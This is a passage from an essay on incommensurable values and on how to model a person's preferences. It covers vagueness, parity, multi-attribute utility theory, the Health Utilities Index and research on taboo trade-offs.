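Suppose the correct rate is 2.5 thousand. Job B's extra hours are then worth 50 thousand and A's extra pay is 40 thousand, so B is better than both A and A+. Someone who did not know the rate might still have no preference between B and A, or between B and A+. On this view, the first premise of the small improvement argument, that neither option is better, is false.

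The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Forrester the view that options can seem incommensurable because of the limits of what people know. Donald Regan argues, in a 1997 volume introduced by Chang, that one of the three standard relations (better, worse and equally good) always holds. This position is attractive to a modeller because the person would have an ordinary utility function, and the only task would be to find it.

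Learning more often does not seem to close a gap in someone's ranking, which suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who needed him. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), argue that no amount of study or expert advice would settle whether duties to one's country outweigh duties to one's parents.

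A defender can answer that some truths about value are beyond anyone's reach. That is hard to refute, but it fits the example of the two jobs badly, because the rate is how much this person values their own free time. If nothing the person thinks, feels or does makes the rate 2.5 thousand rather than 2.4 thousand, it is unclear what they are ignorant of.

### Vagueness

Some people are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs does not settle whether they are bald, because the word "bald" has no exact boundary. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way, and that this explains every apparent case of incommensurability.

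Broome relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, known as sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

Each rate between 1.5 and 3.25 thousand is a sharpening of "better job". Job A is better than job B at rates below 2 thousand, B is better at rates above it, and they are equally good at exactly 2 thousand. On every sharpening, one of these three relations holds, so it is definitely true that A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, but none of the three is definitely true on its own. Adding a thousand to A, which gives A+, only moves the break-even rate from 2 to 2.05 thousand, so it is still indeterminate whether A+ is better than B.

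Vagueness therefore produces the same answers as incommensurability, so a person who declines to call A+ better than B has not told us which applies. If two options are incommensurable, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good, whereas vagueness makes these claims neither true nor false.

Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Henrik Andersson defends a similar view, and both argue that this explanation is simpler. Everyone already accepts that words like "good" are vague, so if vagueness explains the gaps, we don't need to posit a further, more mysterious kind of relation.

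### The collapsing principle

Broome once made a more ambitious argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. It can be set out by keeping job B fixed while job A's salary rises.

1. Assume that for some salaries, say from 90 to 105 thousand, the two jobs are definitely incommensurable.
2. "Better" is vague, so this zone has blurred edges. At 110 thousand, B is definitely not better than A, but it is indeterminate whether A is better than B.
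3. Job A now has an advantage. The claim that A is better might be accepted, while the claim that B is better is definitely false.
4. The collapsing principle states that such an advantage is enough. If X is definitely not better than Y, and Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.
5. So A at 110 thousand is definitely better than B, which contradicts step 2.

The same reasoning applies at the lower edge. A zone of incommensurability could exist only if its edges were perfectly sharp, which is hard to believe of a word like "better". Broome concluded that there is no such zone, only a single band of salaries at which it is indeterminate which job is better.

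Luke Elson found a counterexample to step 4. Suppose someone wants to spend their holiday in a large country and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may or may not be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better. France can only be better by being large, so it would have to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way shows that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction in an ordinary borderline case.

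In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson concludes that the collapsing principle is "either false or empty", because it could be true only if there were no borderline cases for it to apply to. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version, which requires only that Y be at least as good as X. This version avoids Elson's counterexample and still rules out incommensurability. Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, accepts the counterexample and sees no independent reason to believe the weaker version. He still thinks the original principle may hold in common cases, because the preference in Elson's counterexample is so contrived.

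Broome now gives more weight to the idea that a gap has degrees. Raising A's salary from 92 to 112 thousand seems to bring job A closer to being better than B. Vagueness explains this, because A is better only on rates below 2.1 thousand when it pays 92 thousand, but on all rates below 3.1 thousand when it pays 112 thousand. If the two jobs were definitely incommensurable at both salaries, A would be just as far from being better at 112 thousand as at 92 thousand. Broome admits this argument is inconclusive, because someone who believes in incommensurability could explain the degrees another way.

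### Whether a decision can settle the matter

Ruth Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that people can settle a vague question by deciding how to use a word, but cannot settle a hard comparison that way. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, they can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing left to find out. Someone comparing a career in investment banking with one in interior design can stipulate that banking counts as better, but they still will not know which career is better.

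Defenders of vagueness have replied that choosing a career is a major decision, so people feel uneasy about any arbitrary answer. Chang responds with a low-stakes case in which a primary school teacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The teacher may not care much about the answer, but stipulating that one is more beautiful would not make it so.

This objection works against the idea that gaps are only a matter of words, but it is weaker if a person's values are themselves unsettled. Someone who has never decided how much an hour is worth to them might adopt a rate of 2,000 and be content with the result. Others would feel they were making up an answer. Both reactions seem possible, which suggests that the vagueness view may be right about some gaps but not others.

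### Incomparability

Joseph Raz accepted the small improvement argument and concluded that if neither career is better and they are not equally good, they are incomparable. This follows only if better, worse and equally good are the only basic ways in which two things can compare, an assumption Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis.

Raz also has a more substantial reason to believe in incomparability. Many married people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion, so people who put a price on it are not capable of that kind of relationship. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason, and he denies that they would be.

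Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a serious problem for a theory of value, but a modeller of one person's values can accept it, because conventions shape what people value. A greater difficulty is that people can refuse to make a comparison that has an answer, so a spouse's indignation shows only that they do not want to compare the two goods.

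Extreme cases also limit incomparability. Almost anyone would prefer job B to a job with A's hours and a salary of 20 thousand, but many would give up B if that salary were 500 thousand. Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, a very good instance of one may be comparable with a very poor instance of the other. For example, achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal adds more to a life than a lukewarm cup of coffee. So anyone who regards A and B as incomparable has to explain why the comparison fails only in the middle of the salary range.

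What a gap in someone's ranking means matters a great deal if a choice is justified only when the chosen option compares favourably with the alternatives. Chang holds a view of this kind, which implies that no choice between incomparable options can be justified. Amartya Sen's less demanding standard allows any choice that is not worse than an available alternative, so a person could reasonably take either of two incomparable options. Incomparability is therefore a much smaller problem for practical advice under Sen's standard.

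### Rough equality

In everyday speech, two things are roughly equal if they differ only slightly. Carlson (2007) points out in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that rough equality in this sense is compatible with a complete ranking, because the two things are either exactly equal or one is slightly better.

Derek Parfit instead described options that are roughly equal even though they differ greatly, such as the First Poet and the Novelist in his example of a literary prize. He later called such options imprecisely equally good. He insisted that the imprecision does not come from vague concepts or ignorance, and that someone who knew all the facts would know that it exists.

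The idea has some appeal because precision seems to depend on how similar the options are. Parfit thought that two poets could be compared more precisely than a poet and a historian. Similarly, the person choosing a job can easily rank A and A+, which differ only in pay, but not A and B. The range of 35 thousand over which they have no preference could measure the imprecision.

The meaning of rough equality is much less clear. James Griffin also wrote of options being "roughly equal", but Andersson and Herlitz suspect that he meant something like vagueness. Chang interprets rough equality as one option being better, but not by any exact amount. If that is right, the person has a complete ranking and lacks only a unit of measurement. Parfit rejected the vagueness reading of his own view, and Chang's reading is hard to reconcile with his example, in which he denied that either writer was better.

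### Parity and the chain of sculptors

Chang has developed the most detailed case for a fourth relation. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems to have been more creative overall. Chang argues that they are nevertheless comparable, because they are on a par. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) sets out the argument in steps.

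1. Mozart was not more creative than Michelangelo, not less creative and not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and terrible sculptor, because Mozart was far more creative.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect.
4. When two things are very different in kind, such a small difference cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
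5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.
6. None of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so there must be a fourth.

This argument resembles a well-known fallacy, the sorites. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich. Applying the second claim 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems plausible only because "rich" is vague.

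Chang anticipated this objection. She replied that if the argument depended on vagueness, Mozart and Michelangelo would be a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative", and she argues separately that they are not. Elson answers that the vagueness could be in which sculptors are comparable with Mozart. Some may be definitely comparable and others definitely incomparable, with no exact boundary between the two groups. Step 4 would then seem plausible for the same reason that adding one pound seems harmless, even if Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case.

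Elson presents this as a dilemma. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, the argument is most likely a sorites. If it is precise, anyone who believes in incomparability must already think that one tiny improvement can separate what is comparable with Mozart from what is not, and so has no reason to accept step 4. Elson's reply removes most of the support the chain was meant to give parity, though it does not show that parity is impossible.

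A further problem is defining parity. Chang compares it to the distance between London and Glasgow, 345 air miles, which has a size but no direction. Similarly, two things on a par differ in value without either being better. Carlson finds the analogy flawed because distance is not something that one city has more of than another. If the cities are instead compared by how far north they lie, Glasgow ranks above London.

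Carlson defines parity without such an analogy, using only the relation "better than". Two options are on a par if neither is better and a third option links them in a certain way. For jobs A and B, the link could be job C, which has A's hours and pays 115 thousand. C is better than A and not quite better than B, but anything better than C would also be better than B. The definition has other clauses for links that are worse than one of the options. Carlson needs several assumptions to show that the definition matches Chang's idea, including Chang's chaining argument itself. A critic can therefore accept the definition as a description of a pattern and deny that the pattern is a kind of comparison.

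Either way, the definition lets a modeller find the evidence for parity in a record of which options are better than others, without adding a fourth basic relation to the model.

A simpler way to represent parity would be to give each option a range of values and rank it above another only if its whole range is higher. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves mathematically that such ranges are incompatible with parity. In the example of the two jobs, A+ is better than A, so A+'s range must lie wholly above A's, and B+'s must likewise lie wholly above B's. If A+ is not better than B, the top of B's range is at least as high as the bottom of A+'s, and therefore higher than anything in A's. B+'s whole range is higher still, so B+ ranks above A. But the person had no preference between B+ and A either, so no assignment of ranges can represent all four answers.

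### The case against any gap in "better"

A different objection to incommensurability comes from language. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) starts from the fact that words like "taller", "sillier" and "better" share a logic. If someone invents the word "glof" and truthfully says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, a listener knows that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what the word means.

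Dorr and colleagues argue that this shared logic includes a principle they call Comparability. Under this principle, for any adjective F that comes in degrees, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes absurd pairs, such as the square root of two and the Eiffel Tower, since a number is not as tall as anything, even itself. The adjective must also have the same meaning for both things. It is odd to ask whether a seminar is longer than Fifth Avenue because one length is a time and the other is a distance.

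If the principle is correct, one of the two jobs is better or they are equally good, because of how comparatives work. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl note that linguists who study comparatives widely assume Comparability, even though many philosophers reject it. The principle leaves open which job is better and whether anyone can find out, so it is compatible with either ignorance or vagueness.

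Some arguments for Comparability use Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This principle is a serious problem for gaps. Suppose that A+ just counts as a good job and A just falls short. If B is a good job, it is better than A, and if it is not, A+ is better than B. Either way, B cannot be incommensurable with both.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparable options against these arguments. The arguments can be resisted because Strong Monotonicity goes beyond a weaker principle that almost everyone accepts: if one thing is good and another is at least as good, the second is good too. The stronger principle follows from the weaker one only if we also assume Comparability, so its support has to come from its own plausibility. It has some, since it sounds strange to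 say that one job is good and another is not, but that the first is no better.

The implications for preferences are less direct. Dorr and colleagues extend the logic to phrases such as "like at least as much", so a person who likes both jobs must like one at least as much as the other. If preferring a job just means liking it more, preference gaps are impossible too. But if a preference is an overall judgment about what to choose, a person may not have made one, and the grammar of "better" does not show that they have.

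### Required and permitted preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value relations by asking which preferences are reasonable. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A is better than B if rationality requires people to prefer A. The two are on a par if rationality permits people to prefer A and also permits them to prefer B. Someone who prefers Mozart and someone who prefers Michelangelo may disagree without either making a mistake.

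A person can have four attitudes to a pair of options: prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have a gap in their ranking. Each attitude may be rationally permissible or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. One of these is ruled out because it leaves the person no permissible attitude, so there are 15 possible relations between the options.

| Permitted attitudes to A and B | Number of combinations | Relation |
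|---|---|---|
| Only preferring A | 1 | A is better |
| Only preferring B | 1 | B is better |
| Only indifference | 1 | Equally good |
| Only a gap | 1 | Incomparable |
| Preferring A and preferring B, with or without indifference or a gap | 4 | On a par |
| Any other combination, such as preferring A or being indifferent | 7 | No common name |

Rabinowicz regards the 15 relations as logical possibilities and accepts that other considerations may rule some of them out. He defines Parfit's imprecise equality in the same way as parity, so the two ideas are the same on his account.

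The analysis explains why small improvements fail to break parity. Rationality requires everyone to prefer A+ to A, but it may permit one person to rank B above both and another to rank B below both. Each of these two people has a complete ranking, even though the jobs are on a par. The analysis also separates the value of the options from the state of the person choosing, so a gap in someone's preferences is only one of the permitted responses to parity.

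Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, uses the same model to argue against Broome. It can be vague which preferences are permissible, so a theory can allow for vagueness without giving up incommensurability.

Johan Gustafsson objects to the assumption that preference has only the usual forms. Chang's case for a fourth value relation starts from pairs that resist small improvements, and people's preferences show the same pattern. Gustafsson thinks that if the argument works for value, it should also establish a fourth preference relation, a kind of parity in the person's own attitudes. Rabinowicz's analysis would then have left out a basic attitude, and adding this fifth attitude would raise the number of possible relations from 15 to 31. The objection doesn't affect someone who rejects Chang's argument for both value and preference, and Elson's reply gives some reason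 to do so.

### From the diagnosis to a model

These views lead to different models of the same answers. If there is a correct rate and the person doesn't know it, the modeller should estimate it. With no other evidence, the modeller might treat every rate between 1.5 and 3.25 thousand as equally likely. A then has a 29% chance of being better. The average rate is about 2.4 thousand, which makes B's extra hours worth 47.5 thousand. A's extra pay is only 40 thousand, so B is the better choice under this model. New information about the jobs or the person should narrow the range.

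If the rate is vague, the 29% is only the share of acceptable rates that favour A, not the chance that A is better, because there is no true rate to be uncertain about. The modeller can sharpen the rate by picking a value such as 2 thousand, but should check whether another acceptable value would change the result. Broome regards choosing an option as rational if it is at least as good as all the others on at least one sharpening. Both jobs meet this condition, so the model should not recommend B over A merely because more acceptable rates favour B.

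If the jobs are incomparable, roughly equal or on a par, a modeller who picks a rate is making a judgment that the person has not made. The model should keep the gap. It can rank A+ above A and B+ above B, and leave each version of A unranked against each version of B. The person may later commit to one of the jobs, but that would be a new fact about their values, not one the model had left out.

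If the gap remains after the person has learned the relevant facts, the modeller can ask them to try out a trade-off rate between the goods. Someone who willingly adopts a rate and accepts its results may have had vague values. If they still regard the question as open, the modeller has good reason to represent the gap itself.

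## Putting several goods on one scale

A person who adopts a rate of exchange between pay and free time can measure both on one scale. At 2 thousand a year for each weekly free hour, job A scores 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 and job B scores 50 + 2 × 30 = 110. On this model the person is indifferent between the jobs, so they would prefer A+, which is job A with a raise of 1 thousand and scores 111, to B. An ambivalent person doesn't fit this model, because they still have no preference between A+ and B.

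The calculation is a simple case of multi-attribute utility theory, which combines several goods, or "attributes", into one utility function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the theory its standard form in a 1976 book. The theory is the best reply defenders of a single utility function have to the claim that people value too many different things to fit on one scale. It requires only that a person be willing to exchange pay for free time at some rate, not that both be forms of some deeper value such as pleasure.

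Many different values may still fit on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pluralism the most obvious argument for incommensurability but adds that pluralism alone does not entail it. The sense that one good cannot replace another does not entail it either. In an example from James Griffin, someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream takes two scoops of it over one of chocolate, but may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate. Comparison could also fail for someone with only one value, such as pleasure. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Ruth Chang points out that such differences could make two pleasures incomparable.

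### When separate scores can be combined

The theory takes over von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, including completeness, and adds conditions on how the goods relate to one another.

Preferential independence concerns options without risk. Suppose the jobs also differ in commute length. Pay and free time are preferentially independent of the commute if the person ranks combinations of pay and free time the same way however long the commute is. The condition fails if the person would give up 2 thousand for a free hour when they live next to the office, but 4 thousand when they spend two hours a day on trains. A sum of separate scores, one for each good, can represent the person's ranking if there are at least three goods, every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, and some technical conditions hold.

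Salary is utility independent of free time if a person's preferences between gambles on salary do not depend on how much free time they have. This condition fails if the person would risk part of their salary for a chance of a higher one when they have 30 free hours a week, but not when they have 10. The full version, given in *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States* (Torrance, Boyle and Horwood, 1982), requires every group of goods to be utility independent of the remaining goods.

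A stronger condition, additive independence, can be tested by offering a person a choice between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the excellent job, with 90 thousand and 30 free hours, or the poor one, with 50 thousand and 10. The second gives an even chance of job A or job B. Both gambles give an even chance of the high salary and an even chance of the long free time, and differ only in whether the two advantages come together. Someone who satisfies additive independence is indifferent between the gambles.

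Which of these conditions holds determines the formula, as Torrance, Furlong and colleagues explain in *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions*.

### Adding and multiplying

Let *p* be a score for pay that runs from 0 at 50 thousand to 1 at 90 thousand, and let *t* be a score for free time that runs from 0 at 10 hours to 1 at 30. The poor job has a utility of 0 and the excellent job a utility of 1. Under additive independence, the utility of a job is

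u = w₁p + w₂t, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The weight w₁ is the utility of job A, which has the best pay and the worst hours, and w₂ is the utility of job B. The modeller can measure both with lotteries between the excellent job and the poor one, as with the traveller and Bangkok.

If utility independence holds but additive independence fails, the two weights do not add up to 1, and the formula needs a further term:

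u = w₁p + w₂t + (1 − w₁ − w₂)pt.

The table compares three people who each give A and B equal utility. It adds a middle job that pays 70 thousand, leaves 20 free hours, and is assumed to score 0.5 on each good.

| | Weights of 0.5 | Weights of 0.4 | Weights of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A, or job B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Middle job | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Even chance of A or B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
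| Even chance of excellent or poor job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pay and free time are complements for the person with weights of 0.4. Money is of limited use without the time to spend it, so this person prefers the middle job to either A or B. The goods are substitutes for the person with weights of 0.6. Having one is fairly satisfying and having both is not much better, so this person prefers either A or B to the middle job and would rather avoid the gamble that might leave them with neither.

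With more than two goods, the general formula is

1 + ku = (1 + kw₁u₁)(1 + kw₂u₂)(1 + kw₃u₃)…,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores on each good, and k is the number that gives the best possible option a utility of 1. When the weights add up to 1, k is zero and the additive formula applies. Torrance and colleagues cite Keeney and Raiffa's advice that, with four or more goods, these two forms are the only practical ones to consider.

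The formula can represent someone who wants a balanced life, so it is much more flexible than the complaint that utility theory "just adds things up" suggests. But it still assigns one number to every option, so none of the three people in the table could have a gap between A and B.

### Finding the weights

People often describe weights as degrees of importance, as in "free time matters twice as much to me as money". Such statements can't be interpreted without the range of each good. In the two-job example, the salaries are 40 thousand apart and the free hours are 20 apart. The person values each free hour at 2 thousand, so the whole range of free time is worth 40 thousand, the same as the range of pay, and each good has a weight of 0.5. If the best salary on offer were 130 thousand instead of 90, the range of pay would double to 80 thousand. The weights would become 2/3 for pay and 1/3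 for free time, although the person's attitude to both goods hadn't changed.

The modeller therefore asks about particular exchanges, such as how much salary the person would give up to go from 10 free hours to 30, or which good they would raise to its best level first if they had the poor job. Asking several such questions also lets the modeller check the answers against each other. Suppose a person says that a free hour is worth 2 thousand, and that a commute shorter by ten minutes is worth one free hour. The shorter commute should then be worth 2 thousand. If the person says 1.2 thousand, at least one of the three answers has to change.

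Lotteries are hard for many people to think about, so Torrance and colleagues avoided them when they interviewed 112 people at home about children's health. They described a chronic condition and asked how many years of healthy life would be as good as 70 years with that condition. Someone who answered 56 years gave the condition a value of 56/70 = 0.8. Checking the independence conditions for each person takes long and tedious questioning, so the researchers assumed the conditions held and then tested how well the resulting formula predicted answers about further health states.

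### The Health Utilities Index

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 puts eight aspects of health on one scale: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible combinations. Perfect health scores 1, death scores 0, and conditions worse than death have negative scores. Researchers use the scores to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. Guidelines in Canada, France and Australia recommend the index for this purpose.

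Each level of each attribute has a published multiplier, which is 1 for no problem and lower for worse problems. SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025) gives the formula:

u = 1.371 × (product of the eight multipliers) − 0.371.

For example, the *Joint Canada/United States Survey of Health Derived Variables Documentation* gives a near-sighted person with no other problems a score of 0.973, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.98 for vision. Suppose someone needs glasses, needs a hearing aid to follow group conversations, and has what *The Health Utilities Index (HUI®)* describes as mild to moderate pain that prevents no activities. The multipliers are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.894. The score is 1.371 × 0.894 − 0.371 = 0.854, so ten years in this condition count as much as about eight and a half years in perfect health.

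The multipliers come from a survey of a random sample of residents of Hamilton, Ontario. *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018) describes the interviews. Respondents imagined living in each condition for the rest of their lives, with the same home, income, friends and family as now. They placed between 14 and 18 conditions on a drawing of a thermometer that ran from "least desirable" to "most desirable". For four to nine of these conditions, they then chose between living in the condition for certain and entering a lottery that gave either perfect health or the alternative, which was death or the worst condition in the system. The interviewer varied the chance of perfect health until the respondent was indifferent between the two options.

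A later Japanese study, *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020), shows why the formula multiplies. It measured how much each attribute takes away when it is at its worst level and everything else is normal. On a scale where the drop from perfect health to the worst condition is 1, complete blindness takes away 0.58, complete deafness 0.46, and the most severe pain 0.53. The eight losses add up to 4.50, whereas an additive formula would need them to add up to 1. The losses must therefore overlap, and multiplying accounts for this by making a second serious problem take away less than it would from a healthy person.

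| | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.371 × product − 0.371 | 1.003 × product − 0.003 |
| Multipliers for glasses, hearing aid in groups, mild to moderate pain | 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 |
| Score with all three problems | 0.854 | 0.884 |
| Worst condition in the system | −0.36 | −0.002 |
| Agreement with scores from a separate survey | 0.88 (73 conditions) | 0.74 (53 conditions) |

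For these mild problems, the multipliers are almost identical in the two countries. The scores differ mainly because death falls at different points on the scale. In Canada, a condition is as bad as death once the product of its multipliers falls to about 0.27, whereas in Japan almost no condition is as bad as death. Noto and colleagues think the difference probably reflects attitudes to conditions worse than death, but say it needs more research.

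The agreement figures in the last row are the main evidence for the method. They are intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) reports the Canadian figure and concludes that the formula predicts directly measured scores well. The health index therefore shows that goods as different as sight, happiness and freedom from pain can be put on one useful scale.

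It gives much less support to the claim that each person has such a scale. The scores are averages, which can be calculated even when people disagree. In Japan, 226 of the 774 people in the main survey placed the worst condition level with death or below it, and the other 548 placed it above. The score of −0.002, practically the same as death, describes neither group well.

The interviews also left no room for ambivalence. The lottery questions ended when the respondent was indifferent, so someone unsure over a wide range of chances still received one number. Feeny and colleagues state that the interviewers assumed people had well-developed preferences that they could not readily put into words. If some respondents had no such preferences, the interview would have created a number for them, and the final score would not show this.

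Half of the 504 respondents said that two of the eight attributes had mattered most to their answers, and another 21% named three. Only 6% said that none had mattered more than the rest. This may mean that few people weigh eight things at once, but the interviewers invited such answers by asking whether "one or two" characteristics figured more importantly, and many respondents named more than two. Feeny and colleagues conclude that people thought carefully about how each condition would affect their lives, but they also quote a verdict that many respondents to a New Zealand postal survey for a different health index did not understand the task.

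Health indices also differ from each other in structure and scores. *Review and critique of health related multi attribute utility instruments* finds the differences so large that the result of an economic evaluation may depend on which index researchers choose.

### Weights that change with the question

The clearest sign that a single scale fails for one person's values is a rate that changes with how the modeller asks for it. The person who said job A would have to pay 85 thousand to be as good as B implied that a free hour is worth (85 − 50)/20 = 1.75 thousand. The same person chose B over A when A paid 90 thousand, which implies a rate above 2 thousand. No weights fit both answers, and a more complicated formula does not help, because the answers contradict each other about the same two jobs.

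If repeated answers scatter around 2 thousand in no particular direction, the person may have a rate and report it imprecisely, so the average is a sensible estimate. But if matching always gives a lower rate than choosing, averaging the two produces a number that predicts neither kind of answer. The modeller could instead trust one kind of question more, or keep a range of weights.

A steady rate may still be misleading, because a person who has to give a figure may say 2 thousand, remember it, and repeat it whenever anyone asks. The small improvement test is an easy way to check this. If the person is still torn between A+ and B, they said 2 thousand only because they were asked for a figure, and it doesn't show how they weigh the two goods.

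### Refusals to trade

Some people will not name a rate of exchange between goods. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that when people are asked what their children, their loyalty to their country or their acts of friendship are worth in money, they find the question morally offensive, not just confusing or too hard.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied such reactions in five experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In the first two, people faced trade-offs that put a price on a sacred value. They responded with moral outrage and "cleansing", or efforts to rid themselves of the taint of the offending thought. The third and fourth experiments, on "forbidden base rates", found that racial egalitarians were the least likely to use such information and the angriest at people who did. People thus object to certain ways of thinking as well as to acting on the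 result, so an interviewer may offend a respondent merely by asking for a price.

The blog post *Tetlock the Prophet* quotes the definition of a sacred value from the 2000 article. A moral community treats such a value as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparisons and trade-offs with ordinary values. For a modeller, this definition combines two different ideas. If a life has infinite significance compared with money, the life always ranks higher, and a person who holds this view answers at once when asked to choose between them. If the two can't be compared, there is no ranking, and the person refuses to answer or rejects the choice.

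In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied individual judgment and used the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not trade for any amount of another good. *What's bad is easy* treats this work and Tetlock's as the two main foundations of research in the area. It also notes that people in Tetlock's research typically call a trade-off taboo when asked to express something they value in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars.

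When people refuse to put a price on something they value, it may help to try a measure other than money before concluding that they won't trade it off against other goods. With the health index, for example, someone who would be appalled to put a price on their eyesight may be willing to say what risk of death they would accept to get it back. If they refuse only when the measure is money, they object to pricing their eyesight rather than to comparing it with other goods.

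Refusals to make trade-offs also weaken under other kinds of pressure. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Economists argue that such trade-offs are unavoidable because resources are scarce. For example, a hospital that declines to pay for a very expensive operation has in effect capped what it will spend to save one patient.

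Accepting a tragic trade-off does not show that a person's sacred values had a hidden price all along. The hospital's choice sounds taboo when described as a patient's life against a million pounds, and tragic when described as that life against the lives of other patients whom the same million could treat. Someone who accepts the trade-off under the second description has agreed to weigh lives against lives, and may still refuse to weigh a life against money. Accepting a trade-off described as routine is stronger evidence of a price, since nothing sacred is on the other side. Even then, the person may simply have stopped noticing what was at stake.

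The same problem affects surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a forest or a species. A respondent who says zero or refuses to name a sum may be indifferent to the forest, may care a great deal but think the government or the polluter should pay, or may put the forest above any amount of money (a lexical ordering). The answers look the same in the data whatever the reason, and treating them all as a value of zero would be a serious mistake.

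A researcher can ask someone who says that nature has no price whether they would give up almost all their income to save one more tree. A person with a true lexical ordering, who ranks nature above everything else, would say yes. Most people who say nature has no price would presumably refuse, perhaps because they need the money for their children. They may think that nobody should sell the forest, which is a view about what people may do and does not imply that trees outrank everything else.

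### Whether friendship forbids comparison

Joseph Raz offers a more principled defence of refusing to trade. He claims that the refusal is part of being a companion because of what it symbolises. On this account, a modeller who persuades someone to price a friendship has not measured its value, because the person has given up part of what made it a friendship.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar view by a different argument. She holds, roughly, that something is good if it is rational to value it, and that a comparison between two goods is neither true nor false unless making it serves some practical purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, strictly speaking, this is a theory of indeterminacy, since Anderson does not say that the comparison is false. She describes three situations in which comparison has no point, and Chang replied to each in 2001.

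| Anderson's reason not to compare | Her example | Chang's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing is boring or pointless | Ranking all works of art by their aesthetic value | People sometimes do need to compare such goods |
| It makes sense to follow a whim | Deciding what to do on a Sunday afternoon | This covers only a small range of choices |
| The goods play different roles in deliberation | Saving one's dying mother by giving up a friendship | Goods can be comparable without sharing a value |

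Chang's first reply is strong when somebody has to choose. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings has to compare them, even though nobody needs a ranking of every painting in the world. The modeller nearly always faces a choice like the museum's, because people seek advice when they have a decision to make.

The case of the mother and the friend is harder. Anderson thinks that a decent person would ask what they owe to each of them, not which relationship is worth more. That seems right as a description of how people think. But the person still has to act, and "I owe more to my mother" is a ranking of the two actions. A utility function can represent that ranking without implying that the person reached it by adding up benefits.

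People also often make small exchanges between friendship and money. Someone who works overtime on Friday instead of meeting friends has traded an evening of their company for pay. No friend would think this ends the friendship, whereas selling the friendship itself would end it. Raz's argument is convincing about the sale, but it does not show a gap between job A and job B, even if the person would spend B's extra hours entirely with friends.

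A defender of the standard framework can also represent the refusal to sell, by treating "10 thousand pounds, received for dropping a friend" as a different outcome from "10 thousand pounds", with a much lower utility. This captures why the money would feel tainted. But if the modeller may redescribe an outcome whenever a person's answers don't fit, the theory can fit any answers and so predicts nothing. The new description should therefore explain other choices too, such as a refusal to accept 5 thousand pounds for the same betrayal.

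### Whether minds use a common currency

So far the examples of refusal have involved lives, forests and friends. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, set such cases aside and argue that the problem is everywhere, including in choices between cameras, flats, and jobs that differ in pay, location and hours. They think people have no general scale of value in their heads, whether it is called utility (by economists) or liking (by psychologists). People can compare options only by a more specific standard, which Walasek and Brown, following Chang, call a covering value.

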